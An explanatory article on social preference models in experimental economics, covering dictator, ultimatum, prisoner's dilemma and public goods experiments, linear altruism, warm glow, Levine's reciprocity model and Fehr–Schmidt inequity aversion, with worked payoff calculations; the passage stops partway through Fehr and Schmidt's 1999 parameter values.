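# Social preference models (inequity aversion, payoff-sum maximisation) and where they fail in one-shot games

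## One-shot games and what an outcome-based preference is

In social preference models, people care about the money others receive as well as their own. Economists built these models to explain laboratory results that simple self-interest cannot. Strangers who will never meet again and who earn real money from their choices often give some of it away, cooperate when cheating would pay better, or refuse money because somebody else is getting much more. One family of models adds other people's payoffs, at some weight, to a person's own. The other is based on inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. Both fit the basic results reasonably well, but they ran into difficulty when experimenters held the payoffs fixed, changed something else about the situation, and found that people behaved differently.

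Much of the evidence comes from one-shot games, in which people play once with someone they will not meet in the game again. Outside the laboratory, people may be generous because they hope for a later favour or a good reputation, and an observer cannot easily tell such motives from concern for the other person. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, a long review of the field, give this as the reason so many researchers rely on anonymous one-shot experiments with real money. They also note that such experiments may entirely leave out some of what matters in relations between people. Small stakes do not seem to explain participants' generosity, since experimenters have seen many of the same behaviours with sums of up to $10,000.

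### Dividing money: the dictator and ultimatum games

In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum such as $10. The dictator decides how much to pass to a second participant, who starts with nothing and has no choice to make. A payoff maximiser, someone who cares only about their own money, keeps all of it.

Most dictators give something. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled about 25 years of these experiments and found that 64% did, with an average gift of 28.3% of the money (figures as reported in a later meta-analysis, Cochard and Flage's 2023 *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*). Zhang and Ortmann reran Engel's analysis in 2014 and it held up, except for how he had coded experiments that let dictators take money as well as give it. Other summaries put the average gift somewhat lower, at around 20% in Fehr and Charness's review. The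 average doesn't describe a typical dictator well, because gifts cluster at nothing and exactly half, as Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) note in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a survey of one-shot experiments.

In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts the offer, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A payoff-maximising responder accepts any positive amount, and a payoff-maximising proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount available.

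Actual offers are far larger. Cochard and Flage cite a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen in which proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of positive offers. That rejection rate is modest only because most offers are decent. Most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

In the ultimatum game, responders' choices are better evidence of motives than proposers' choices. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer, which no payoff maximiser would do, whereas a generous proposer may simply be afraid of rejection. Comparing ultimatum offers with those in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, helps to separate fear from generosity. *Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison across many countries. A conference draft of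 the paper, which drew on 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results, reported average offers of 41.5% in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game. The difference, which seems to reflect fear of rejection, was about 18 percentage points in the most economically developed countries and 6 in the least developed, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Fear does not fully explain ultimatum offers, however, since several researchers have found that proposers offer more than they believe the responder would require.

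Experimenters also run the ultimatum game with simultaneous moves. The proposer names an offer while the responder, without seeing it, names the smallest offer they would accept. If the offer is at least as large as the demand, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise both get nothing. Demanding more than the minimum can never earn a responder more money and may earn them less, so the payoff-maximising strategy is still to demand the minimum, but responders demand more. Some researchers report that responders reject slightly more often in this version than when they see the offer first.

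### Cooperating: the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

In both games above, one player's gain is the other's loss unless the responder destroys the money. In a social dilemma, the players can make the total larger, but each does better by leaving that to somebody else. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, in dollars, are a running example, with the first player's payoff listed first in each cell.

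| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 14, 14 | 7, 17 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 17, 7 | 10, 10 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets $14 by cooperating and $17 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets $7 by cooperating and $10 by defecting. Defecting earns $3 more either way, so a payoff maximiser defects without having to guess what the other player will do. Two payoff maximisers therefore get $10 each, although they could have had $14 each if both had cooperated.

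In the general form, T is the payoff of a lone defector (17 here), R the payoff for mutual cooperation (14), P the payoff for mutual defection (10) and S the payoff of a lone cooperator (7). A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Many researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation yields the largest total. Here 2R is 28 and T + S is 24.

The same numbers come out of a public goods game. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *e* and contributes some amount *c* to a common pool. Every unit in the pool, whoever put it there, pays *m* to every player, where *m* is the marginal return. Player *i* therefore ends up with

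*e* − *cᵢ* + *m*(*c₁* + … + *cₙ*).

The marginal return is below 1, so a player who contributes a dollar gets back less than a dollar, and a payoff maximiser contributes nothing. It is also above 1/*n*, so the group as a whole gets back more than a dollar. With two players, an endowment of 10 and *m* = 0.7, each player gets 0.7 × 20 = 14 if both contribute everything. If only one does, that player gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the other gets 10 + 7 = 17. If neither contributes, both keep 10. Cooperating therefore costs a player 3 and gives the other player 7. The only real difference from the table is that a public goods game also allows partial contributions. If both put in 5, each ends with 12.

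*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people cooperated in eight versions of the game with different payoffs. In one experiment, 162 British students and 160 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played all eight without learning any results until the end. In another, 1,609 workers from the same marketplace played a single version each. Cooperation ranged from 28% to 49% among the students, from 40% to 60% among the workers who played every version, and from 47% to 64% among those who played once. The version closest to the running example paid 600 to a lone defector, 500 for mutual cooperation, 400 for mutual defection and 180 to a lone cooperator. In that version, 38% of the students cooperated, compared with 50% of the workers who played every version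 and 47% of those who played once. A fair guess for the running example is that between two fifths and half of people would cooperate, perhaps a little more, since its lone cooperator loses less.

For payoff maximisers, the sizes of the four payoffs should make no difference so long as their order stays the same, because defecting always pays more. But cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, the most robust result across Gächter and colleagues' experiments. They found no reliable effect of the money a cooperator loses when the other player defects. By contrast, in *Risk and Temptation* (2018), Mengel pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and concluded that this risk best explained why cooperation differed between one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data using only games that met both payoff conditions,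 the effect of risk largely faded, though only 36 games were left.

Researchers often measure how mild the conflict of interest is in public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas by dividing the gain from mutual cooperation by the distance between the highest and lowest payoffs. This gives (14 − 10)/(17 − 7) = 0.4 in the running example and 2*m* − 1 in any two-player public goods game. The meta-analysis *Institutions and Cooperation* covers 2,340 records of the two games, including repeated ones, and finds more cooperation where this number is higher. Averages do not show how contributions are distributed, however. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) let pairs of players contribute any amount, once. Contributions clustered at nothing, half and everything. When the benefit of cooperating was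 raised relative to its cost, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, but a substantial group still gave exactly half.

### Payoffs, utilities and equilibria

This shows that people choose by more than money, not that they choose badly. Economists distinguish a player's payoff, which is the money they receive, from their utility, which is whatever their choices maximise. Saying that a dictator gets higher utility from splitting $10 evenly than from keeping it all means only that the dictator picks the even split when both are available. The reason may be kindness or wanting to feel better afterwards. "Unselfish" covers both motives in this literature because it refers only to money.

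An experimenter can set the players' payoffs but not their utilities. Fehr and Charness observe that the experiments are therefore not strictly games, since a game includes a description of what the players want. Researchers keep the usual names for convenience. The distinction affects which outcomes are equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could raise their own utility by changing only their own choice. If each player's utility is simply the money they receive, the running example has exactly one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection.

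Now suppose both players instead assign utilities of 14 to mutual cooperation, 12 to being a lone defector, 10 to mutual defection and 4 to being a lone cooperator. Such a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is now one too. Which choice is better depends on what the player expects. If *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating gives an expected utility of 14*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and defecting gives 12*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above 0.75. The payoff table is the same as before, but it no longer determines what a sensible player does.

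Nash equilibrium does not always give a precise prediction, even for payoff maximisers. In the simultaneous ultimatum game, an offer of $5 matched with a demand of $5 is a Nash equilibrium, because a proposer who offers less is rejected and gets nothing, and a responder who demands less still receives $5. Predicting a tiny offer requires the further assumption that responders will not make demands that can only lose them money.

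An outcome-based preference is one in which utility depends only on who receives how much. If *s* stands for everybody's choices and *πᵢ*(*s*) for the payoff those choices bring to player *i*, then the preference is outcome-based when

*uᵢ*(*s*) = *vᵢ*(*π₁*(*s*), …, *πₙ*(*s*))

for some function *vᵢ* that stays the same from one game to the next. All the information about the choices enters through the payoffs. The identity of the players may count, so a person may value a sister's dollar above a stranger's, although anonymity removes that possibility in the laboratory. The name of an option has no place in the formula. Nor has a lie that somebody told on the way to the outcome, or an alternative that somebody passed over. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, identify dependence on monetary payoffs as the one property that all social preference models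 share, for all their differences in detail.

The function *vᵢ* can otherwise have any shape, so it can represent altruism, selfishness or spite. Inequity aversion, payoff-sum maximisation and maximising one's own payoff are all special cases.

### The argument from equal payoffs

The definition leaves the shape of the preference open, so an experimenter can test the whole class of outcome-based preferences without knowing which one is right. The experimenter creates two situations with identical payoffs and sees whether people act the same way in both.

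1. A person's utility depends only on who gets how much money.
2. The person's preferences are the same in both situations.
3. Both situations offer the same payoffs to the same people, and the person's beliefs about what others will do either do not matter or are equal in the two.

The person therefore behaves the same way in both, unless they are indifferent between options or make an error. This prediction is called invariance. If behaviour changes by more than error can explain, at least one premise is false.

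In an ultimatum experiment that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher published in 2003, responders could accept a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves, or reject it and leave both with nothing. These payoffs did not depend on what else the proposer could have offered, yet responders accepted more often when the proposer's only alternative had been to keep all 10 than when it had been an even split. According to Capraro and Perc, no model of social preferences can explain this difference.

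Capraro, Halpern and Perc argue that, as long as utility is outcome-based, many of the experimental results remain unexplained even if players minimise regret or guard against the worst case instead of maximising expected utility. In their view, allowing for limited powers of calculation does not help either, since it takes little arithmetic to see how to keep $10.

A defender of outcome-based preferences has better options, though, since the argument does not show which premise failed. One is to deny that preferences stayed the same. When experimenters assign participants to the two situations at random, the groups start out alike on average, but the instructions themselves might change what people want, and sometimes they may well do so. But if this is used as a general defence, so that each new wording can bring its own utility function, no pattern of choices could ever count against the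 theory. Fehr and Charness ask how to explain generous behaviour in some experiments and selfish behaviour in others without arbitrarily assuming that preferences differ between them, and a defence of outcome-based preferences should meet that standard.

The other option is to deny that the situations were equal. Participants may misread the payoffs or take into account money from outside the experiment. More often, their beliefs about what the other player will do differ between the situations. Ross and Ward (1996) found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether they called it the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". Suppose the players have the utilities of 14, 12, 10 and 4 from the example above. If one name leads them to expect cooperation with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.7, they cooperate under the first name and defect under the second,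 even though their preferences are outcome-based and do not change.

Gächter and colleagues found evidence that beliefs matter in this way. They asked participants how likely the other player was to cooperate. With payoffs held constant, students who were certain of cooperation were an estimated 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate than students who were certain of defection. Part of that link may run the other way, since cooperative people may expect others to be like them. It is still strong enough that a change of behaviour in a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma is little evidence about preferences unless the experimenter has also measured or controlled what the players expected. A dictator does not have to guess what anyone else will do, and neither does a responder who has already seen the offer, so experiments with these two roles test the first premise most directly.

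## Adding other people's payoffs to one's own

The simplest alternative to selfishness is to add the other players' payoffs to one's own at a fixed rate. Player *i*'s utility is then

*uᵢ* = *πᵢ* + *w* × (the sum of the other players' payoffs),

where *w*, the weight on others, is what a dollar in somebody else's pocket is worth to player *i*, in dollars of their own. The idea goes back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) let another person's happiness count for a fraction of one's own. Capraro and colleagues credit the version with monetary payoffs to John Ledyard, who discussed it in a 1995 survey of public goods experiments.

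Someone who puts a weight of *w* = 0 on other people's payoffs maximises only their own. At *w* = 1 a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, so the person maximises the sum of payoffs. A negative *w* represents spite, a willingness to pay to make others poorer. Because people may differ in their weights, a theorist with enough freedom to choose them could fit almost any single experiment. A stronger test is whether the same distribution of weights fits several games at once.

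### Cooperation and group size

In the running example, cooperating costs a player $3 and gives the other player $7, whatever the other player does. It therefore raises utility when 7*w* is more than 3, or *w* is above 3/7. For a player with *w* = 0.5, cooperating against a cooperator gives a utility of 14 + 7 = 21, and defecting gives 17 + 3.5 = 20.5. Against a defector, the figures are 15.5 and 15, so this player cooperates whatever they expect the other to do. If between two fifths and half of people would cooperate in this game, then under this model that many must value a stranger's dollar at about 43 cents or more.

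Expectations about the other player's choice matter again when the cost and benefit of cooperating depend on that choice. In the version that paid 600, 500, 400 and 180, cooperating with a cooperator costs 100 and gives the other player 320, which is worthwhile if the weight *w* on the other player's payoff is at least 0.31. Cooperating with a defector costs 220 and gives only 200, so *w* must be at least 1.1. Players with weights between these two values, including payoff-sum maximisers (*w* = 1), want to match the other player's choice.

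In a public goods game, each unit a player contributes costs 1, brings *m* back to the contributor and brings *m* to each of the *n* − 1 others. The player contributes if

*m*(1 + *w*(*n* − 1)) ≥ 1.

With two players and *m* = 0.7, this again gives *w* ≥ 3/7. A payoff-sum maximiser (*w* = 1) always contributes, because the condition becomes *mn* ≥ 1, which holds in every public goods game. Group size matters for people who care less about others. With *m* = 0.4, *w* must reach 1/2 in a group of four but only 1/6 in a group of ten, because contributing a dollar costs 60 cents net and gives 40 cents each to nine people instead of three. If the marginal return stays the same, larger groups should contribute more.

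Most experiments on group size have used repeated games, with mixed results. Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments found a moderate positive effect, significant only at the 10% level. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2014) had Mechanical Turk workers play once, in groups of four or forty, with 10 cents each and *m* = 0.5. The average contribution was 3.9 cents in the small groups and 6.9 cents in the large ones, and the share of people who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%. Both changes are in the direction the linear utility predicts, though the samples were small (62 and 66 people). It is striking that a fifth of the people in the large groups kept everything, when contributing all 10 cents would have cost them 5 cents and given the other 39 players 195 cents in total.

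In a second experiment, Barcelo and Capraro held the total benefit fixed instead. A cooperator paid 10 cents and the other players shared 30 cents, so the other player got all 30 in a pair, and each of the other ten got 3 in a group of eleven. The linear utility depends on the others' payoffs only through their sum, so anyone with *w* of at least 1/3 should cooperate in both cases. But 41% cooperated in pairs and 26% in groups of eleven. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, about 75 people per condition), but if it is real, people do not simply add up the benefits to everyone else.

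The results of both experiments fit a model in which the weight a player puts on each other person's payoff shrinks as the group grows, but less than in proportion to the number of people in it. If players cared about the average payoff of the others instead of the total, that would explain the drop in the second experiment, but group size should then make no difference in the first.

The linear utility does better in the follow-up, Capraro and Barcelo (2015), *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II*. Each contributor gave up 10 cents, and every member of the group received 5 cents for each of the first ten contributors, so any further contribution helped nobody. Someone who puts a moderate weight on others' payoffs should therefore contribute more readily as the group grows towards ten, and less readily once there is a good chance that ten others have already contributed.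 Among 1,195 people in groups of 3 to 100, cooperation rose with group size up to 15 and then fell slowly. Capraro and Barcelo put the turning point at 15 because cooperation was highest there, which makes the fit look better than it is, and a quadratic regression on the same data found no significant relation. The rise is steep and looks reliable, but the exact shape after it is less certain.

### Equal splits and the price of giving

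If a dictator puts weight *w* on the recipient's payoff, passing a dollar to the recipient changes the dictator's utility by *w* − 1. A dictator with *w* below 1 keeps everything, and one with *w* above 1 gives everything away. At exactly 1, the dictator is indifferent between all divisions. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer the even split, which is one of the two most common choices. Public goods games raise the same difficulty, because whether contributing another dollar raises a player's utility does not depend on how much the player has already put in. The model predicts that everyone contributes all or nothing, yet a substantial group gives exactly half.

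A natural fix is to let the value of the other person's money depend on how much each person already has. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, studied such preferences by varying the price of giving. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous recipient in eight or eleven problems. A token might be worth three points to the student and one to the recipient, or the reverse. Across the problems, giving the recipient one point cost the student between a quarter of a point and four points. The experimenters picked one problem at random and paid 10 cents a point. A student with a linear utility would pass every token when the price was below *w* and none when it was above.

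GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, tests whether choices are consistent. Roughly, if a student chooses division A when B was available, no chain of the student's other choices should rank B above A. If a student's choices pass, some well-behaved utility function of the two payoffs could have produced them. Only 18 of the 176 students broke this rule or a stricter version of it, and only three did so by more than a small margin. By comparison, 78% of simulated people choosing at random would have failed the test with eight problems, and 95% with eleven. This is good evidence that students had stable preferences over payoffs when nothing but the payoffs changed. It does not show whether those preferences would hold if anything else changed, and Andreoni and Miller thought that other features of the situation were likely to matter.

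They found that 43% of the students fitted one of three simple types exactly. Some kept everything. Some always equalised the two payoffs, as a person with a maximin preference (a concern to raise the payoff of whoever receives least) would do here. The third type always gave the tokens to whoever got more points for them, which is payoff-sum maximisation. Andreoni and Miller assigned the remaining students to whichever type came closest and estimated a curved utility function for each of these looser groups:

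*u* = (*a* × *own*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *other*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *a* is the weight on one's own payoff, and ρ determines how willing the person is to trade one payoff for the other. At ρ = 1 the function is the linear utility again, with *w* = (1 − *a*)/*a*. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the person cares more and more about whichever payoff is smaller. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the estimates for the looser groups.

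| Type | Fits exactly | Exact or closest fit | Tokens kept by looser group, price ½ | Price 1 | Price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 22.7% | 47.2% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| Maximin | 14.2% | 30.4% | 66% | 62% | 57% |
| Payoff-sum | 6.2% | 22.4% | 38% | 72% | 91% |

The students closest to payoff-sum maximisation gave generously when giving was cheap and hardly at all when it was expensive. Those closest to maximin passed slightly more tokens when each was worth less to the recipient, since otherwise the payoffs would have been more unequal. No single value of *w* produces the maximin pattern. The eleven exact payoff-sum maximisers also behaved much as the theory suggests when the price was 1 and the total was the same whatever they did. Six kept everything, three split evenly, one gave everything away, and one split the smaller sum but kept the larger.

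Andreoni and Miller checked their estimates against other games. For a prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier, with 200 rounds and randomly assigned partners, the estimates imply a cooperation rate between 6% and 22%. The actual rate was 20%, which is encouraging, although the predicted range is wide.

The curve doesn't fully explain equal splits, either. At a price of 1, someone with this utility function divides the money evenly only if *a* is exactly one half, so the function can explain gifts of 30% or 40% but not why so many people give 50%. The maximin type does explain this, but only by assuming that people care about nothing except the smaller payoff. In *Other Regarding Preferences*, a survey of the experiments, Cooper and Kagel (2009) agree with Andreoni and Bernheim that people who split evenly are probably following a social norm in order to appear fair, rather than maximising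 any smooth function of the payoffs.

### Warm glow

People may also give because they enjoy giving, whatever it does for the recipient. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, called this enjoyment a warm glow. In his model a donor's utility depends on what she keeps, on the total that a charity or other public good receives, and separately on the size of her own gift. A purely altruistic donor's utility depends only on the first two.

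Suppose a woman gives $50 to a charity, and the government then taxes her $10 and gives it to the same charity. If she is a pure altruist, she cuts her gift to $40, which restores the consumption and charity income she had already chosen. If she also values her own gift, she cuts it by less than $10, because a smaller gift brings her less satisfaction. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) note in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* that government spending displaces rather little private giving in practice. Pure altruism alone cannot easily explain this.

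A one-for-one gift in a dictator game could come from caring about the recipient or from enjoying the act of giving, known as warm glow. To separate these motives, the experimenter has to change how much the gift benefits others while keeping its cost to the giver the same. Palfrey and Prisbrey ran a four-player public goods game that allows this. Each player held a token with a private value between 1 and 20, and could either keep it for that value or contribute it, in which case every player received a fixed amount. They ran the game with four different amounts and concluded that warm glow mattered and the benefit to others did not.

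Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, reanalysed their data and disagreed. When contributing had a net cost of 5, nobody contributed if the others would get 3 each, but 60% did if the others would get 15 each. At a net cost of 1 or 2, the figures were 27% and 79%. When contributing cost nothing, the amount made little difference (88% and 86%). Levine attributes the disagreement to their statistical model, which let the warm glow vary from player to player but gave everyone the same concern for others, and so averaged people who cared a great deal with many who did not care at all. His comparison is simple and rests on few observations in some cells, but a warm glow that depends only on the size of one's gift cannot produce differences that large. It also cannot explain the higher contributions in Barcelo and Capraro's groups of forty.

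### Rejected offers and Levine's repair

A responder in the ultimatum game has a reason to turn money down if they put a negative weight *w* on the proposer's payoff, but not under the warm glow or Andreoni and Miller's curved utility. Accepting a share *s* of the money gives the responder a utility of *s* + *w*(1 − *s*) and rejecting gives zero, so the responder rejects when *w* is below −*s*/(1 − *s*). For an offer of 20%, that means a weight below −1/4.

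According to Fehr and Schmidt, responders reject 40% to 60% of offers below 20%. Rejecting an offer of 20% takes a weight below −1/4 on the other player's payoff, and rejecting 10% takes a weight below −1/9, so at least 40% of people would need a negative weight. But in Engel's meta-analysis 64% of dictators gave something away, which takes a weight of at least 1. Together these groups come to more than 100% of the population, even before counting selfish people, who neither give nor reject. The samples differ, so the sum is only a rough check.

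Levine found a sharper contradiction within the ultimatum game itself. He used experiments that Roth and colleagues had run in four countries, and looked only at the last of ten rounds, when players had had time to learn. Proposers were dividing $10. He grouped their 130 proposals by what the proposer demanded:

| Proposer demands | Share of proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| about $5 | 28% | 100% |
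| about $6 | 52% | 82% |
| about $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

Proposers and responders came from the same population, so the same weights have to explain both columns. Levine supposed three types, altruistic, normal and spiteful, who make the three demands in that order. For 65% of responders to accept a demand of $7, all the altruists and some but not all of the normal players must accept it. Normal players must therefore be indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so 3 + 7*w* = 0 and *w* = −3/7. If the acceptance rate for $6 is taken as 80%, a demand of $6 is worth 0.8 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = 3.43 to a normal proposer, and a demand of $7 is worth 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = 3.71. Normal players should therefore demand $7, but most people demanded $6. Levine tried several other distributions of weights, and none of them worked. People spiteful enough to reject as often as responders did would demand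 more than proposers did.

His solution was to let the weight depend on whom one is dealing with. Each player has a basic level of altruism *a*, between −1 and 1, and player *i* puts the weight

(*aᵢ* + λ*aⱼ*)/(1 + λ)

on player *j*'s payoff. If λ is zero, this is the linear utility. If λ is positive, people are kinder to kind people and nastier to spiteful ones. Nobody can see another player's *a*, so players infer it from what the other does, and a demand for $7 marks the proposer as spiteful.

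Levine settled on λ = 0.45, with *a* = −0.22 for normal players and −0.9 for spiteful ones. A normal player who faces a demand of $7 then puts a weight of (−0.22 − 0.405)/1.45, or about −0.43, on the proposer's payoff, and is on the edge of rejecting. When proposing, the same player feels much less hostile towards a responder who has shown no spite, and so demands less. With an altruist's *a* set at the 0.29 that Levine took from another game, though, a normal player values a demand of $6 only slightly more than one of $7 (about 4.27 against 4.25).

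The other game was the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to claim 80% of a growing pot or to pass and let it double. Levine estimated the altruists' *a* from the last move, then tested the unchanged model on the earlier moves. By his calculation, players lost an average of 1.5 cents a game by not making their best choice, against 14.5 cents if everyone is assumed to be selfish. Contributions in the final round of a public goods experiment by Isaac and Walker also roughly matched the model. With *m* = 0.3, they were zero in groups of four and 7% in groups of ten. With *m* = 0.75, they were 29% and 24%, though the model predicts more in the larger group.

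Levine's utility is not outcome-based in the sense defined earlier, because the same responder can value two identical divisions of the money differently if the proposers' moves reveal different characters. The model still predicts no giving in the dictator game. Since *a* stays below 1, no dictator should pass a dollar at a cost of a dollar. Levine conceded this and suggested that very altruistic players are close to indifferent and may choose somewhat at random.

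The amount of spite is just as hard to believe. With Levine's parameter values, a fifth of people would give up nearly 70 cents to take a dollar from a stranger they know nothing about, and another 52% would give up about 22 cents. Levine himself noted that Van Huyck and colleagues had seen very little spite in a four-person public goods game that allowed it.

Part of Andreoni and Miller's experiment allows a more direct check, because it let 34 students destroy money. The experimenters fixed how many tokens the student and another participant held, and the student chose what every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. When the student held 20 tokens and the other 110, or 10 against 130, Levine's normal and spiteful types, together 72% of people, would set the value at zero. Only eight of the 34 students lowered the value at all in the first case and seven in the second, and only one student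 ever set it at zero. Students hardly ever lowered it when they held more tokens than the other participant. Destroying each cent of the other participant's money also cost students least when the other was ahead, so those who did destroy money may have been mildly spiteful or may have disliked having less than somebody else.

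## Inequity aversion

Levine let the weight on another person's payoff depend on that person's character. A simpler possibility is that it depends on who has more. Someone may gladly give to a person who has less but resent money going to a person who has more. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt built a utility function on this idea, which they called inequity aversion, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They wanted a single model to explain results that seemed contradictory. When two people bargain, they tend to divide the money fairly evenly, but when several people compete for a deal, they accept extremely uneven divisions.

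### The utility function

With two players, the utility is

*uᵢ* = *πᵢ* − *αᵢ* × (how far *i* is behind) − *βᵢ* × (how far *i* is ahead).

A player cannot be both behind and ahead, so at most one of the two deductions applies. For a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6, receiving $5 while the other player also receives $5 gives a utility of 5. Receiving $2 while the other gets $8 gives 2 − 6 = −4, and receiving $8 while the other gets $2 gives 8 − 3.6 = 4.4.

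This is the linear utility from the previous section, except that the weight on the other's payoff changes where the two payoffs are equal. The weight is −α/(1 + α) for a player who is behind and β/(1 − β) for a player who is ahead, so the person in the example has *w* = −1/2 when behind and *w* = 3/2 when ahead.

With *n* players, each player compares themselves with every other player and averages the results:

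*uᵢ* = *πᵢ* − (*αᵢ*/(*n* − 1)) Σ max(*πⱼ* − *πᵢ*, 0) − (*βᵢ*/(*n* − 1)) Σ max(*πᵢ* − *πⱼ*, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players *j*. Dividing by *n* − 1 keeps the importance of inequality relative to money the same in groups of any size. Without it, being a dollar behind everybody would hurt nine times as much in a group of ten as in a pair. The comparisons always involve the player's own payoff. A player who has less than two others does not care how those two divide their money, as long as both stay ahead.

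Fehr and Schmidt restricted the parameters to β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. The first restriction means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They based it on a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank divisions of money between themselves and another person. For a given income of their own, people strongly disliked the other person earning more, and many also disliked the other person earning less, but not as much.

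The model keeps β below 1 because a player with β = 1 who was ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead by a dollar, which is implausible. There is no similar reason to limit α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar only if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is still $1.25 at α = 4.

The lower limit, β ≥ 0, excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist but left them out because they would hardly change the predictions. In an ultimatum game, for example, a responder's decision about a low offer depends only on α.

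The model also assumes that people use equality as their standard of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt defend this assumption only for the laboratory, where participants arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles by lot. They note that outside the laboratory it is an open question whom people compare themselves with. Bewley found in interviews, for instance, that workers in non-union firms compare their pay with their colleagues' pay and not with pay elsewhere.

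### Dictators

A dictator who passes *t* dollars out of 10, up to half, has a utility of

10 − *t* − β(10 − 2*t*) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*t*.

Each dollar passed costs the dictator a dollar and closes the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile only if 2β is more than 1. A dictator with β below 1/2 keeps everything, while one with β above 1/2 gives until both have the same and then stops, because any further dollar would put the dictator behind. With β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4, giving $3 is worth 4.6 and giving $5 is worth 5.

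The model produces both of the most common choices, zero and half, where the linear utility gave no reason for an even split. But it predicts no gifts in between, except from dictators with β exactly 1/2, who are indifferent between all gifts from zero to half. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, 60% of dictators gave something between nothing and half, while only about 20% gave nothing and about 20% gave half. The results in an early version of Andreoni and Miller's study were closer to the prediction, with 40% giving nothing, 40% giving half and 20% giving an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that the data clearly refute this prediction.

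They suggested letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap. Suppose the loss from being *d* dollars ahead is *d*²/16. A dictator with $10 then gives exactly $3, which is worth 7 − 1 = 6, while giving $2 or $4 is worth 5.75. This explains gifts between nothing and half, but not even splits, because being a few cents ahead causes almost no loss, so a dictator giving $5 would do better to give slightly less. The model can explain both if the dislike starts steeply for some people and builds gradually for others, but it then has more free parameters and is harder to use.

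A β above 1/2 may also be unrealistic, since it implies that a person would rather a poorer stranger have a dollar than keep it themselves. Cooper and Kagel report that Rotemberg considers this an implausible degree of altruism and does not think a curved function helps. An even split is weak evidence for such a high β, because the person may only be following a norm.

### Responders and proposers

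In the ultimatum game, accepting a share *s* below one half gives the responder a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), and rejecting gives zero. The responder therefore accepts if

*s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The responder's rejection threshold is 20% of the money with α = 1/3, 33% with α = 1, and 44% with α = 4. It never reaches 50%, however large α is. A responder with α = 1 rejects $3 out of $10, because its utility is 3 − 4 = −1, and accepts $4, because its utility is 4 − 2 = 2. Responders always accept offers of half or more, because rejecting them would destroy all the money, and no reduction in inequality is worth that when β is below 1.

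A proposer with β above 1/2 offers half, for the same reason as in the dictator game. Other proposers would like to keep more but risk rejection. If they knew the responder's α, they would offer the responder's acceptance threshold. Usually they don't, so they weigh a larger share against a greater risk of getting nothing.

Levine found that no single weight in the linear utility explained both offers and rejections. Inequity aversion solves this problem by using two parameters. The same person can be hostile when behind, which α governs, and generous when ahead, which β governs.

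### The 1999 parameter values

Fehr and Schmidt inferred values of α from the smallest offers that responders accept in ultimatum experiments. Some responders in every experiment reject offers close to an even split, so Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 10% of people have α = 4. They judged that at least another 30% insist on a third of the money (α = 1), that about 30% insist on a quarter (α = 0.5), and that the rest accept anything (α = 0).

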